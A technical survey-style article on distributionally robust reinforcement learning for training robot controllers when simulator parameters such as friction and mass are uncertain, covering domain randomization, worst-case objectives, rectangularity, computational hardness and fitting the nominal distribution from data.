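# Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning over Simulator Parameters

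## Training a policy when the simulator's parameters are uncertain

Distributionally robust reinforcement learning over simulator parameters is a method for training controllers, mostly for robots, when the physical properties of the real machine aren't known exactly. In reinforcement learning, a program improves its behaviour by trial and error. Engineers usually run the trials in simulation because trials on hardware are slow and expensive, and can damage the robot or hurt someone. But a simulator needs values for friction, mass, motor delay and other properties, and the designer has only rough estimates of them. The designer therefore starts with a probability distribution over these values and, because that distribution may be somewhat wrong, trains the controller to perform as well as possible under the worst distribution close to it. This approach falls between two simpler ones, training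 for the average over the original distribution and training for the single worst case.

### Policies, returns and families of simulators

A policy, written π, is the rule that picks a robot's actions. At each time step it receives the system's state (positions and speeds, or what the sensors measure of them) and outputs an action, such as a torque for each motor. The system then moves to a new state, partly by chance, and the designer's reward function scores the result numerically, for example by adding points for progress and subtracting points for a fall. One run from start to finish is an episode. Its total reward is usually a discounted sum, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where γ is slightly less than one, so later rewards count for less.

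The simulator parameters, written ξ, are the physical quantities a user can set in a simulator. *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (Muratore, Ramos and colleagues, 2021) gives masses, friction coefficients, time delays and surface appearance as examples. The same policy earns different rewards on ice and on rubber, so we write J(π, ξ) for the expected total reward that policy π earns when the parameters are ξ. The expectation is over everything random within an episode, such as the starting position and any randomness in the policy's choices, with ξ held fixed.

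The standard model of such a task is the Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, rewards and transition probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. A simulator with adjustable parameters therefore defines a family of decision processes, one for each ξ. In *Sim-to-Real Powertrain Vibration Control via Model-Based Assisted Domain-Randomized Reinforcement Learning*, Yonezawa, Yonezawa and Kajiwara (2026) use this formulation for a car's powertrain, the shafts and gears between motor and wheels. Six physical parameters vary: two masses, three damping coefficients and the width of the backlash, which is the play between gear teeth. Each may lie up to 50 percent above or below its nominal value, and the simulator draws one set of values at the start of each episode and keeps it to the end.

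The policy normally does not receive ξ as an input, but a policy with memory can infer some of it from earlier steps. For example, if a robot's wheels spun when it last accelerated, the floor is probably slippery. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) gives small examples in which a policy that uses its history beats every policy that looks only at the current state, because the first transition reveals which dynamics apply.

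### Why one parameter setting is not enough

The obvious procedure is to measure the robot, enter the best estimates into the simulator and train there. In *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2026) distinguish two problems that can then arise. The reality gap is the difference between the simulated and real environments, and the performance gap is the difference between the returns the same policy earns in each. Only the performance gap has to be small, because a policy can transfer from a crude simulator as long as it does not rely on anything the simulator models inaccurately. Aljalbout and colleagues therefore regard exact replication of the real world as unnecessary as well as impossible.

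Wrong parameter values are one cause of the reality gap, alongside simplified contact models, numerical integration error and batteries whose voltage drops under load. Physical properties such as friction and mass are hard to measure precisely, and some change over time. Muratore and colleagues describe a typical case in which the simulator underestimates friction and the policy learns motor commands too weak to get the real robot moving. Training makes the problem worse because the optimizer searches for any behaviour that earns reward in the simulator, including behaviour that works only because of a modelling error.

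Yonezawa and colleagues tested how a classical controller, which involves no learning, performs away from the parameter setting it was designed for. They designed it for the nominal model of their powertrain and measured the error between the desired and actual motion. The error was 0.589 on the nominal model, the lowest of any method they compared, but 3.38 with the parameters at one extreme of their ranges and backlash present. The extreme case is harder in itself, since the error with no control also rose, from 2.69 to 4.12. However, that is an increase of about half, while the controller's error grew nearly sixfold.

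For some tasks, no single parameter setting is correct, however carefully the designer measures. Jenelten, Ishtaweera and colleagues (*Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot*, 2026) trained a policy in simulation that rode a kilometre-long mountain-bike trail at an average of 3.26 metres per second. They point out that friction on such trails fluctuates as ground conditions change.

Tests in simulation also don't always show which policy will work on the real machine. *Learning to Drift with Individual Wheel Drive* (2025) trains a car to slide through figure-eights, and compares a policy trained with every kind of randomization to policies that each had one kind left out. The fully randomized policy succeeded in 75 percent of 100 simulated trials, and the one trained without random disturbances succeeded in 80 percent. That difference is within chance, so the simulated results are no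 reason to prefer either policy. Only the fully randomized policy worked on the real car. The paper attributes this to the disturbances, which stand in for effects that the model leaves out, so the experiment is better evidence for variety in training than for varying friction or mass in particular. It also illustrates a limit of everything that follows, since no distribution over ξ covers physics that the simulator cannot represent at any setting.

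### The average, the minimum and the ground between

Domain randomization is the usual method. The designer chooses a nominal distribution p0 over the parameters, draws a new ξ from it for every training episode, and maximizes the average return. *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (2020) uses friction as an example. A user who doubts the measured value specifies a wide range of values and trains on all of them, usually with equal probability. The hope is that, if the range is broad enough, the real robot will be like another draw from it. In an early success, Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017) trained policies only in simulation to push an object with a robot arm, and the policies performed about as well on the real arm (*Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*). *Learning When to Stop* (2026) describes domain randomization as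 the dominant remedy for the mismatch between simulation and reality.

A policy can perform well on average over p0 while failing badly at a value of ξ that has little weight in p0. *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments* (2022) accepts optimizing the average where experience shows that it predicts performance in use, but calls it unacceptable where safety or regulation demands good behaviour in rare conditions that nobody can validate beforehand. The consequences of a failure also depend on what p0 describes. If p0 describes variation across a thousand robots, a policy that fails at a value with probability 0.1 will fail on about a hundred of them. But p0 may instead describe the designer's uncertainty about a single robot, which has one true ξ. If that is the value at which the policy fails, the robot will fail every day.

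The same problem affects safety limits. *SPiDR* (2025) shows that a policy can keep a safety cost within its budget on average over the randomized simulators and still exceed that budget on the real system.

The powertrain experiment shows how an average can flatter a fragile controller. Over 100 random draws of the parameters, the classical controller had a mean error of 0.65 and a standard deviation of 0.50. The policy that Yonezawa and colleagues trained by domain randomization alone had a mean of 0.95 and a standard deviation of 0.34. Anyone who compared the means would keep the controller that breaks down at the edge of the range. (The figures also suggest that the randomized training had come nowhere near the best achievable average, which is a failure of the optimization and not of the objective.)

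Lee (2026) warns in *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* that widening p0 involves a trade-off, because wider randomization makes the policy more conservative and less precise. The objective also remains an average after widening, so a newly added parameter value with little weight still has little influence.

Minimax training ignores how probable each value of ξ is. The designer specifies which values are allowed, and training maximizes the return at the worst of them. The policy is then guaranteed to earn at least that minimum at every allowed value, but a nearly impossible value counts as much as a common one. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, give this equal treatment as the reason worst-case methods can be too conservative for practice. Worse, Muratore and colleagues point out that without limits on the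 adversary, there are always conditions under which the policy cannot succeed. For example, if the allowed set includes a floor so slick that every policy earns zero on it, and zero is the lowest possible return, then all policies have the same minimum, and training has no basis for choosing between them.

Distributionally robust training keeps p0 without trusting it completely. The designer names an ambiguity set, the set of distributions for which the policy must be prepared. Here it is a ball: all distributions q whose distance D(q, p0) from the nominal one is at most a radius ρ. The policy's score is its average return under the worst distribution in the ball. Writing E_p0 and E_q for averages over ξ drawn from p0 and from q, the three objectives are:

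| Training | Quantity to maximize over π |
|---|---|
| Domain randomization | E_p0[J(π, ξ)] |
| Minimax | min over ξ of J(π, ξ) |
| Distributionally robust | min over q with D(q, p0) ≤ ρ of E_q[J(π, ξ)] |

The radius connects them. For any fixed policy,

min over ξ of J(π, ξ) ≤ min over q in the ball of E_q[J(π, ξ)] ≤ E_p0[J(π, ξ)].

The right-hand inequality holds because p0 belongs to the ball, so the worst average over the ball cannot exceed the average under p0. The left-hand inequality holds because an average is never below the smallest value being averaged. When ρ is zero, the ball contains only p0, and the objective is domain randomization. As ρ grows, the ball includes more distributions, so the policy's worst average falls or stays the same. Once the ball contains every distribution that puts all its probability on a single value of ξ, the worst average equals the minimum over ξ,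 and the objective is minimax training.

In this second limit, the minimum must be taken over the values to which q can assign probability, and some distances never let q assign probability to a value that has none under p0. If there are finitely many values, each with positive probability under p0, the usual distances all give the minimax objective at some finite radius. If the range of values is continuous, the worst average may only approach the minimum as ρ grows.

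The order of "max" and "min" also matters. The designer first fixes a policy and then searches for the distribution that is worst for it, so different policies can have different worst distributions. In practice, training alternates between searching for a policy and searching for the worst distribution. All three objectives are hard to solve exactly. Grand-Clément notes that even maximizing the average return over two possible sets of dynamics, with one drawn at the start and kept, is intractable in general. Robot learning therefore relies on approximate training.

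### A friction example

Suppose a wheeled robot must cross a floor whose friction coefficient is 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8, with nominal probabilities 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3. Three policies are available. Policy A drives fast and earns a return of 100 on the two rougher floors, but it slides away on the slick one and earns 0. Policy B drives slowly and earns 60 on the slick floor and 75 on the others. Policy C drives at a moderate speed and earns 40 on the slick floor and 90 on the others.

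| Policy | Friction 0.2 | Friction 0.5 | Friction 0.8 | Average under p0 | Minimum | Average if friction 0.2 has probability 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 100 | 100 | **90** | 0 | 70 |
| C | 40 | 90 | 90 | 85 | 40 | **75** |
| B | 60 | 75 | 75 | 73.5 | **60** | 70.5 |

Domain randomization selects A, which has the highest average score (90), while minimax training selects B, which has the highest minimum (60). C ranks second on both measures. It averages only 5 points less than A and scores 40 on the slick floor, where A scores 0. Compared with B, it scores 20 points lower on the slick floor but 11.5 points higher on average. The designer could not match C by mixing A and B. Running A in a third of the episodes and B in the rest also averages 40 on the slick floor, but only 83.3 on the other floors, compared with C's 90.

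To see when C wins, look at how the averages move with the distribution. Each policy earns the same at 0.5 as at 0.8 and less at 0.2, so only one number matters: the probability of low friction, q_low. The averages are

- A: 100 − 100 q_low
- C: 90 − 50 q_low
- B: 75 − 15 q_low

The lines for A and C cross at q_low = 0.2, where both policies average 80. The lines for C and B cross at q_low = 3/7 (about 0.43), where both average 68.6. A has the highest average when q_low is below 0.2, C when it is between 0.2 and 3/7, and B when it is above 3/7. For all three policies, the worst distribution in a ball is the one with the largest q_low the radius permits, so the robust objective selects the policy with the highest average at that q_low. Neither of the other two objectives ever selects C with this p0. The radius needed to reach a given q_low depends on the distance used to define the ball.

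In this example, the designer could also have arrived at C by setting the probability of low friction in p0 to 0.3 and running ordinary domain randomization. That works because all three policies perform worst on the same floor, and that floor is easy to identify. Neither condition is guaranteed when there are several parameters and the policy is still training. For the powertrain, at the extreme setting where the classical controller's error was 3.38, the domain-randomized policy's error was 1.36. At the opposite extreme, the classical controller's error was 1.49 and the domain-randomized policy's was 2.60. Reweighting p0 by hand toward the classical controller's worst setting would therefore have put more weight on the wrong extreme for the domain-randomized policy. The distributionally robust objective instead weights the settings according to where each policy performs worst.

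The guarantee for C covers only its average over floors drawn from the true distribution, which is at least 75 if the true q_low is at most 0.3. A robot that always runs on the slick floor still earns 40 under C, and only B would earn 60 there. Anyone who cares about how each individual robot performs, however rare its floor, therefore has a reason to choose a policy closer to the minimax one.

### Origins of the idea

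The idea comes from operations research. Kuhn and colleagues trace it to a 1958 study by Herbert Scarf of how much stock a newsvendor should order when only the mean and variance of demand are known. For decades, most such work defined the ambiguity set by moments like these. Very different distributions can share the same moments, however, so the sets included many implausible ones. In 2013 Ben-Tal and colleagues proposed using all distributions within a given radius of a reference distribution instead. Work on sequential decisions developed separately. Grand-Clément dates decision processes with worst-case transition probabilities to 1973, and credits Xu and Mannor with the seminal distributionally robust version, in which the transition probabilities are themselves random and follow an uncertain distribution. The form that *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents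 as standard places a ball around the distribution of the next state, separately for every state and action. A ball around the distribution of friction or mass is different, because these parameters usually stay fixed throughout an episode.

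## Deciding what may vary: parameters fixed for an episode or transitions at every step

A designer who wants protection against a wrong friction value must first decide whether the floor's friction is unknown but constant for a whole episode or can change at every step. Both choices lead to a ball of distributions with a worst member, but the resulting policies can behave very differently, and some are much harder to compute than others.

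### One draw per episode or a new choice at every step

With a parameter-level ball, the simulator draws ξ once, at the start of the episode, and keeps it. Suppose there are N possible values, ξ₁ to ξ_N. A fixed policy has one return for each of them, and its average under a distribution q is

q₁ J(π, ξ₁) + q₂ J(π, ξ₂) + … + q_N J(π, ξ_N).

This expression is linear in q, so once the designer has run the policy in all N simulators and recorded the returns, they can find the worst distribution without further simulation. They shift probability toward the lowest returns as far as the radius allows. Policy A from the friction example earns 0, 100 and 100 on its three floors, and these returns are enough to find its worst distribution in any given ball.

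With a transition-level ball, each time the robot acts, an imagined opponent called the adversary picks the worst next-state distribution from the ball for the current state and action.

The two models can give different worst-case returns even in a task with two steps. A robot climbs a ramp and then slides a crate along the same floor. The climb earns 1 point if friction is high, and the slide earns 1 point if friction is low. If friction is fixed for the episode, the total is 1 whether it is high or low. Every distribution over friction therefore gives an average of 1, and a parameter-level ball of any radius leaves the return unchanged. But an adversary that chooses friction separately at each step can choose low friction for the climb and high friction for the slide, so the robot earns 0.

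A small ball reduces the effect but does not remove it. Suppose high and low friction are equally likely at each step under the nominal model, and the ball lets either probability rise to 0.6. The adversary can then cut the expected reward from 0.5 to 0.4 at both steps, for a total of 0.8. If the robot repeats the task 50 times in one episode, its expected reward falls from 50 to 40, although it would still earn 50 on any floor with constant friction.

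Grand-Clément gives a similar example in which the episode never ends. A system has two positions and earns 1 point whenever it stays where it is. One set of dynamics always sends it to the left position, and another always sends it to the right. An adversary that alternates between them holds the return at 0. If the adversary must commit to one of them, or to a fixed random mixture of the two, the return never falls below about 5 out of a possible 10, with a discount factor of 0.9.

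The right model depends on the physics. A robot's payload weighs the same throughout an episode, which suggests a parameter-level ball, whereas a gust of wind may last a single step. Bäuerle and Glauner (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes and Their Connection to Risk Measures*, analyse problems like the gust, in which the equations of motion are known, an independent random disturbance enters at every step, and only the distribution of that disturbance is uncertain. They consider known equations realistic for many technical processes. A simulator with an uncertain friction coefficient doesn't fit that description, because the equations themselves are uncertain.

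An advantage of transition-level balls is that they can cover errors that no setting of ξ reproduces, such as a tyre flexing in a way the simulator leaves out. But the adversary may combine such errors into sequences that no real machine would encounter.

Some quantities change only rarely, such as friction on the mountain-bike trails that Jenelten and colleagues describe. Grand-Clément presents a model for such cases, known as "lightning does not strike twice", in which the adversary may depart from the nominal transitions at most k times per episode. Standard methods can solve the problem if the state includes the number of departures so far. However, the controller must know that number, and a robot on a trail observes only that its wheels slipped, not which distribution produced the slip. *On the Foundation of Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2023) classifies adversaries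 more generally, from those that make one permanent choice to those that react to the whole history, and treats restricting their power as a necessary part of modelling.

### Rectangularity, and why a shared parameter violates it

Researchers call a set of possible dynamics rectangular if the adversary can choose the transitions at each state independently of its choices elsewhere. A transition kernel lists the next-state probabilities for every state and action. A set of kernels is s-rectangular if it is a Cartesian product with one factor per state, and sa-rectangular if it is a product with one factor per state-action pair. One can test for s-rectangularity by combining any two kernels in the set, using the first one's transitions at some states and the second one's at the rest, and checking whether the result is also in the set.

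A shared friction coefficient fails this test. Suppose the floor of a building is either slick throughout or rough throughout. The set then contains only those two kernels and excludes the one for a floor that is slick in the corridor and rough in the kitchen. With three friction values and 100 states where friction matters, the set has three kernels, but the smallest s-rectangular set that contains them has 3¹⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷.

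Rectangularity matters because dynamic programming depends on it. Dynamic programming is the standard way to solve a decision process: it computes the value of each state from the values of the states that can follow. For an sa-rectangular set, the robust version solves the equation

v(s) = max over a of min over P in 𝒫(s, a) of Σ P(s′) [r(s, a, s′) + γ v(s′)],

where 𝒫(s, a) is the set of allowed next-state distributions and the sum runs over next states s′. The minimum appears separately at every state. In a rectangular set, one kernel attains all these minima together, so v really is the worst-case return. With a shared friction coefficient, low friction may give the minimum in one state and high friction in another. The equation still has a solution, but it answers a different question. For the ramp and the crate, it gives 0.

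Grand-Clément proves that this happens in general. For a policy that depends only on the current state, the worst return against an adversary that chooses afresh at each step, after seeing the state, equals the worst return over the smallest s-rectangular set containing the original kernels. If the adversary also sees the action, the same holds with the smallest sa-rectangular set. A designer who applies the recursion to the building above therefore prepares for 5 × 10⁴⁷ floors when only three are possible. The recursion never overstates the worst-case return, but it may understate it so badly that the policy becomes useless.

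The failure also affects which actions are best. In another of Grand-Clément's examples, one unknown number p governs the transitions at two states. The adversary prefers p = 1 when the system starts in the first state and p = 0 when it starts in the second. If the system always starts in the second state, the best policy always takes the first action there. If the two starting states are equally likely, the best policy takes that action in the second state only half the time. This can't happen with one known kernel, because a single table of actions is best from every starting state. *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) shows that s-rectangular and sa-rectangular sets are the only ones compatible with dynamic programming if the method has to work for every reward function.

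*Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty* (2024) explains that an sa-rectangular set amounts to letting the adversary see the action before choosing the transition, whereas an s-rectangular set makes it choose before seeing the action. In the second case, a robot can sometimes do better by choosing its actions at random.

### What is hard to compute and what is not

Without rectangularity, even finding the worst-case return of one given policy can be NP-hard. A polynomial-time algorithm for an NP-hard problem would yield one for every problem in NP, and nobody knows whether such algorithms exist. Grand-Clément's proof, adapted from work by Joel Goh and colleagues, uses a map of n cities. The system earns 1 point each time it is in its home city, and there are no actions to choose. The adversary sets the probability of moving along each road, but the probabilities of arriving at a city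 from all the cities, including itself, must add up to one, which links the adversary's choices across cities. To keep the return low, the adversary must delay each visit home. It can delay every visit by the full n steps only if the roads allow a tour that passes through each city once. Computing the worst-case return would therefore show whether such a tour exists, which is a known NP-hard problem.

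That result concerns sets with infinitely many kernels. A parameter-level problem with a finite sample of N parameter values is much easier to evaluate, since it takes N ordinary evaluations followed by one linear minimization over q. The hard part is choosing the sample. A grid with ten values for each of the powertrain's six parameters has a million points. Random sampling needs fewer evaluations, but it can miss a corner of the range where the policy fails.

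Finding the best policy remains hard even when evaluation is easy. Li (2025), in *Computational Hardness of Static Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes*, proves this with only two kernels. In each of n rounds, the policy picks one of two actions. Under the first kernel, action 0 incurs a penalty of w_t in round t and action 1 incurs none, while the second kernel reverses the penalties. The total penalties under the two kernels always add up to the sum of all the w_t, so the larger is at least half that sum. A deterministic policy reaches exactly half only if the w_t can be split into two groups with equal sums, and deciding whether such a split exists is NP-hard. Tossing a fair coin in every round would avoid this difficulty, because the expected total is half the sum under both kernels. Li therefore adds a second decision to each round that penalizes coin tosses, which makes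 the problem NP-hard again.

Li also shows how gradient methods can fail. These methods improve a policy in small steps, so they can stop at a local optimum, a policy that is better than everything close to it but not the best overall. With a single known kernel, there are no such optima if the policy stores separate action probabilities for every state, even though multiplying probabilities across successive steps makes the return non-concave in them. This is no longer guaranteed when a policy is judged by the worse of two kernels. In Li's example, one policy has a worst-case cost of 0 and all its neighbours have higher worst-case costs, but a distant policy has a worst-case cost of −1.

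These results apply directly to parameter-level balls. If there are two parameter values and the ball is large enough to put all the probability on either one, the robust objective is the worse of two returns, which is Li's problem. At radius zero, the objective is an average over two kernels, which is also intractable in general. Even approximation can be hard. *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (2026) proves that, for any discount factor between 0 and 1, there is a margin of error within which finding a near-optimal policy is still NP-hard. Its construction has rectangular transitions and couples only the costs, so a parameter that enters the reward in many states can make the problem hard even when the transitions are rectangular.

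Because of this hardness, even an exact solution to the inner problem, the search for q, gives no guarantee about the policy. Training may still succeed on a particular robot, since NP-hardness concerns the worst instances of a problem, and robots are not designed to reproduce the instances that encode partition problems.

### When the distribution itself is over transition probabilities

The phrase "distributionally robust Markov decision process" usually refers to Xu and Mannor's model. Unlike in a parameter-level ball, the unknown distribution in this model is over the transition probabilities and rewards at each state. The designer supplies nested regions and a minimum probability for each. For example, the true values might lie within 5 percent of the estimate with probability at least 0.5, and within 20 percent with probability at least 0.9. Yu and Xu (2015), in *Distributionally Robust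 Counterpart in Markov Decision Processes*, extend this to regions that don't overlap, which suits a quantity with two likely ranges, and to constraints on means and variances. Chen, Yu and Haskell (2018), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization for Sequential Decision Making*, add balls defined by the Wasserstein distance.

All three models assume that the parameters at different states are independent. They also let the parameters take new values when the system returns to a state, or treat each visit as a new state. Under these assumptions, the expected return depends only on the mean of the transition probabilities and rewards, so the problem reduces to an ordinary robust decision process over the set of possible means. That set is rectangular, so dynamic programming works.

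Shared friction doesn't allow this reduction. Suppose a robot must cross ten stretches of floor and earns 1 point if it never slips. It slips exactly when friction is low, which has probability 0.1. If the whole floor has one friction value, the robot succeeds with probability 0.9. If each stretch has its own independent value, the probability is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. The mean transition probabilities give only the second figure, because they don't capture that a floor with high friction on one stretch has high friction on all of them.

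Yu and Xu mention a model in which the parameters are set once and stay fixed. They call it attractive for statistical reasons but hard to solve, and they don't adopt it. Grand-Clément writes down the version in which the whole kernel is drawn once from an unknown distribution. If ξ determines the kernel, this is the parameter-level objective. Guarantees from the literature on Xu and Mannor's model therefore don't apply to this objective, even though the two share a name.

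### Factor models

Goyal and Grand-Clement (2018), in *Robust Markov Decision Process*, tried to keep some of the links between states without giving up fast algorithms. They write each next-state distribution as a weighted average of r distributions called factors:

P(s, a) = u₁(s, a) w₁ + … + u_r(s, a) w_r.

The weights u are known and differ between states and actions. The factors w are uncertain, but all states share them, so a change in one factor alters the transitions in many states. This form alone restricts nothing, because any set of kernels can be written this way with enough factors. Goyal and Grand-Clement therefore also assume that the adversary chooses each factor independently of the others, which they call r-rectangularity. Under this assumption, they obtain an efficient algorithm and an optimal policy that needs neither memory nor randomness. In their numerical examples,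 this policy does better than one trained on an s-rectangular set, both in the worst case and on the nominal kernel.

Grand-Clément's 2026 notes narrow this result. If the reward depends on the next state, evaluating a policy is NP-hard even with a single factor. The efficient algorithm needs rewards that depend only on the current state and action. With such rewards, any policy without memory has the same worst-case return over the factor set as over the smallest sa-rectangular set containing it. Linking the states therefore has no advantage over using a suitable rectangular set, and the advantage in the numerical examples must come from how the two sets were built.

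Friction doesn't fit the factor model well in any case. If the simulator drew a new friction value at every step, the next-state distribution would be a weighted average of the distributions for each friction value. Those distributions would be known, while the weights would be unknown and the same at every state, which is the reverse of what Goyal and Grand-Clement need.

### Why memory helps

Grand-Clément's simplest example shows how much a policy can gain by inferring fixed dynamics from its own history. From the start state, one action leads to a good state worth 1 point and the other to a bad state worth 0, and the system then returns to the start. Which action is the good one depends on which of two kernels the adversary picked at the beginning. The best policy without memory chooses between the actions with equal probability every time, and its worst-case return is 2.37 with a discount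 factor of 0.9. A policy with memory can choose at random once, observe which state follows, and take the good action from then on, which raises the return to 4.29. With the kernel known in advance, the best return is 4.74.

If the adversary can switch kernels between visits, past observations carry no information about the next step, so the coin toss is optimal again and the return falls back to 2.37. Training against a step-by-step adversary therefore removes any benefit from identifying the parameters, even though identifying them may be the most useful thing a robot could do on an unfamiliar floor.

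Memory also changes the friction example. Suppose the robot could test its grip over the first metre, losing 5 points, and then drive like B on the slick floor and like A on the others. It would earn 55 on the slick floor and 95 on the others, so it would average 95 − 40 q_low. That beats C at every value of q_low, A when q_low is above 1/12, and B when q_low is below 0.8. This policy would therefore be the best choice over most of the range, and the radius would matter much less. A robot that can't test its grip would still have to choose among A, B and C.

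Li's partition puzzle also becomes easy if the policy has memory, because the first round reveals which kernel is in force and the policy can take the free action in every later round. Li excludes policies with memory because storing them can take space exponential in the length of the task. In practice, recurrent neural networks keep the storage small by carrying a summary of past observations from step to step, but they aren't guaranteed to learn the right summary.

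Memory is useful only if the transitions reveal something about ξ. *Solving Non-Rectangular Reward-Robust MDPs via Frequency Regularization* (2023) considers known dynamics with uncertain rewards, such as a warehouse robot that moves predictably but whose electricity price is uncertain. If the set of possible rewards is compact and convex, some policy without memory does as well as any other policy. This is because every policy that uses its history has a memoryless counterpart that takes each action in each state just as often, so the two have the same return under every reward function in the set.

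With enough time, learning can remove the need for a worst-case compromise. *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs* (Wang and Si, 2026) studies tasks that never end and are scored by the long-run average reward per step. The adversary picks one kernel from an arbitrary set and must keep it. A learning policy's regret is the reward it has lost so far compared with the long-run average of the best policy for the true kernel. The paper proves that if the regret per step shrinks to zero under every kernel in the set, the policy is optimal for the robust problem. The proof needs neither rectangularity nor dynamic programming over the set. Because the policy earns the highest possible long-run average under each kernel, it is also optimal under every distribution over kernels. The same policy would therefore be optimal for domain randomization, minimax training and every radius in between.

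The result requires that mistakes can be undone. Wang and Si give an example in which a single decision leads permanently to a state worth 1 point per step or to one worth nothing, and the right action depends on which of two kernels applies. Every policy therefore loses at least half of the available reward under one of the kernels. They avoid such cases by assuming, roughly, that the controller can always get back to any state that matters in the long run, which a walking robot that falls down a staircase can't do.

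A long-run average is also unaffected by any finite loss, however large. Standard learning algorithms keep exploring, and their total regret typically grows with the square root of the number of steps. Wang and Si therefore construct a policy that begins with the best actions for the worst kernel while running a statistical test of whether the observations fit that kernel. If they don't, the policy switches to learning for the rest of the current stage. Its expected total reward is at most a constant below the robust average multiplied by the number of steps, however long the run.

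*Playing against a stationary opponent* (2025) shows that even with an s-rectangular set, near-optimal long-run policies must in general depend on the whole history of states, actions and adversary choices. An episode on a real robot, however, may last only a few seconds, so the robot may collect much of its return before it has learned which floor it is on. How cautiously it should drive until then depends on the probability of a slick floor, and therefore on the nominal distribution and the ball around it.

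## Choosing the nominal distribution and the distance around it

The designer has to choose the nominal distribution and the distance before the radius, because a poor choice of either can leave the most likely error outside the ball at any reasonable radius.

### Where the nominal distribution comes from

The original form of domain randomization draws each parameter uniformly and independently from a range set by hand. This requires no data from the real machine, but the range and the independence are both guesses. Mass and moment of inertia, for example, are usually correlated because a heavier payload tends to have a larger moment of inertia.

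A designer who has recordings from the real machine can fit p0 to them instead. This is called offline domain randomization because the dataset is fixed and the fit needs no further trials on hardware. The dataset consists of transitions, each containing a state, the action the robot took and the state that followed. An early method, DROID, adjusted the simulator until a simulated run resembled a single human demonstration. *DROPO* (2022) estimates the spread of p0 as well as its centre by maximizing a likelihood.

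Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell (2025), in *Provable Sim-to-Real Transfer via Offline Domain Randomization*, describe a variant of DROPO. For each recorded transition, the program draws several values of ξ from the current candidate for p0, puts the simulator in the recorded state, applies the recorded action and collects the simulated next states. It fits a normal distribution to these states using their mean and covariance, and the candidate scores well if the real next state has a high density under that distribution. A search algorithm then looks for the mean and covariance of ξ with the highest total score. The search uses no derivatives, so the simulator can be a black box.

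The third source is a posterior from system identification. The designer starts with a prior distribution over ξ and computes how probable each value is given the recording. In *A Distributional Treatment of Real2Sim2Real for Object-Centric Agent Adaptation* (Kamaras and Ramamoorthy, 2025), a robot arm holds a rope-like object of unknown length and stiffness near one end and must guide the object's whole body toward a target. Kamaras and Ramamoorthy first train a policy with both parameters drawn uniformly from wide ranges and run it once on the real object. They then simulate many runs with known parameters, train a neural network to infer the parameters from a run, and give it the recording of the real run. The network outputs a distribution over length and stiffness, and they train a new policy on values drawn from it.

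The spread of a posterior describes what the designer doesn't know about a parameter, whereas the spread of a distribution fitted by maximum likelihood describes variation that measurement error cannot explain. Suppose a single reading of a mass gives 31 kg, with a measurement error whose standard deviation is 1 kg. With a flat prior, the posterior has a mean of 31 kg and a standard deviation of 1 kg, so the true mass could easily be 30 or 32 kg. The maximum-likelihood fit has the same mean but a standard deviation of zero, because any extra spread would make the reading less probable. A designer who treats the spread of this fit as uncertainty about the mass may be far too confident.

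### Guarantees for offline domain randomization

Fickinger and colleagues restrict p0 to normal distributions with mean μ and covariance Σ, and choose the pair that maximizes

Σ over recorded transitions of log E_ξ∼N(μ,Σ)[P_ξ(s′ | s, a)],

where P_ξ(s′ | s, a) is the simulator's probability of the recorded next state. They assume that the real machine matches the simulator at some true value ξ*, and that the transitions are independent draws. Their first theorem needs four more assumptions:

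- The transition densities are bounded and change continuously with ξ.
- The search covers a closed and bounded range of means and covariances.
- Every recorded transition has a density of at least some c > 0 under every candidate distribution.
- Only the distribution concentrated entirely at ξ* reproduces the real transition probabilities.

Under these assumptions, the estimator is consistent. As the dataset grows, the fitted mean converges in probability to ξ* and the fitted covariance converges to zero. If the log-likelihood of each transition also changes at a limited rate as μ and Σ change, the convergence holds with probability one.

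The third assumption is strong because the candidates include distributions with no spread, so every parameter value in the range must make every recorded transition possible. A simulator without randomness violates this assumption. Fickinger and colleagues show that the first theorem still holds under a weaker version, which allows very small densities if they are rare enough. The fourth assumption excludes parameters that the data can't distinguish. For example, a box sliding to a stop on a level floor slows at a rate that depends on friction but not on mass, so no number of such recordings would reveal its mass. The independence assumption is also doubtful for robots, because consecutive steps of one run depend on each other.

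The second part of the analysis compares fitted with uniform randomization by bounding the gap, on the real machine, between the best possible return and the return of the policy trained in simulation. For uniform randomization over M candidate simulators, with episodes of H steps, *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021) proved a bound that grows as √(M³H log(MH)). With a fitted distribution, Fickinger and colleagues obtain √(MH log(MH)), which is smaller by a factor of M. If the simulators all differ clearly from one another, fitting lowers the bound from M³ log(MH) to M² log(MH), also a factor of M.

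To derive the factor, suppose some policy loses at most C in every simulator, compared with the best policy for that simulator. The domain-randomized policy has the highest average return under p0, so its average loss is also at most C. No loss is negative, so p0(ξ*) times the loss at ξ* is at most C. The loss on the real machine is therefore at most C / p0(ξ*). This bound is MC for a uniform distribution over M simulators, and at most 2C for a fit that puts at least half its probability on the true simulator.

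This argument works for any p0 and shows that a good one puts enough weight on the true parameters. But it compares upper bounds, and a larger bound doesn't prove that the gap is larger. The guarantee also requires a "sufficiently large" dataset, and the theorem doesn't specify a size. For continuous parameters, Fickinger and colleagues replace p0(ξ*) with the probability of a small neighbourhood of ξ*. They conclude that fitting is strictly better because the uniform bound diverges as the neighbourhood shrinks. That doesn't follow, since the bound holds for a range of neighbourhood sizes and one may use the size that gives the smallest bound. If no setting of ξ reproduces the real machine, an error term remains however much data there is.

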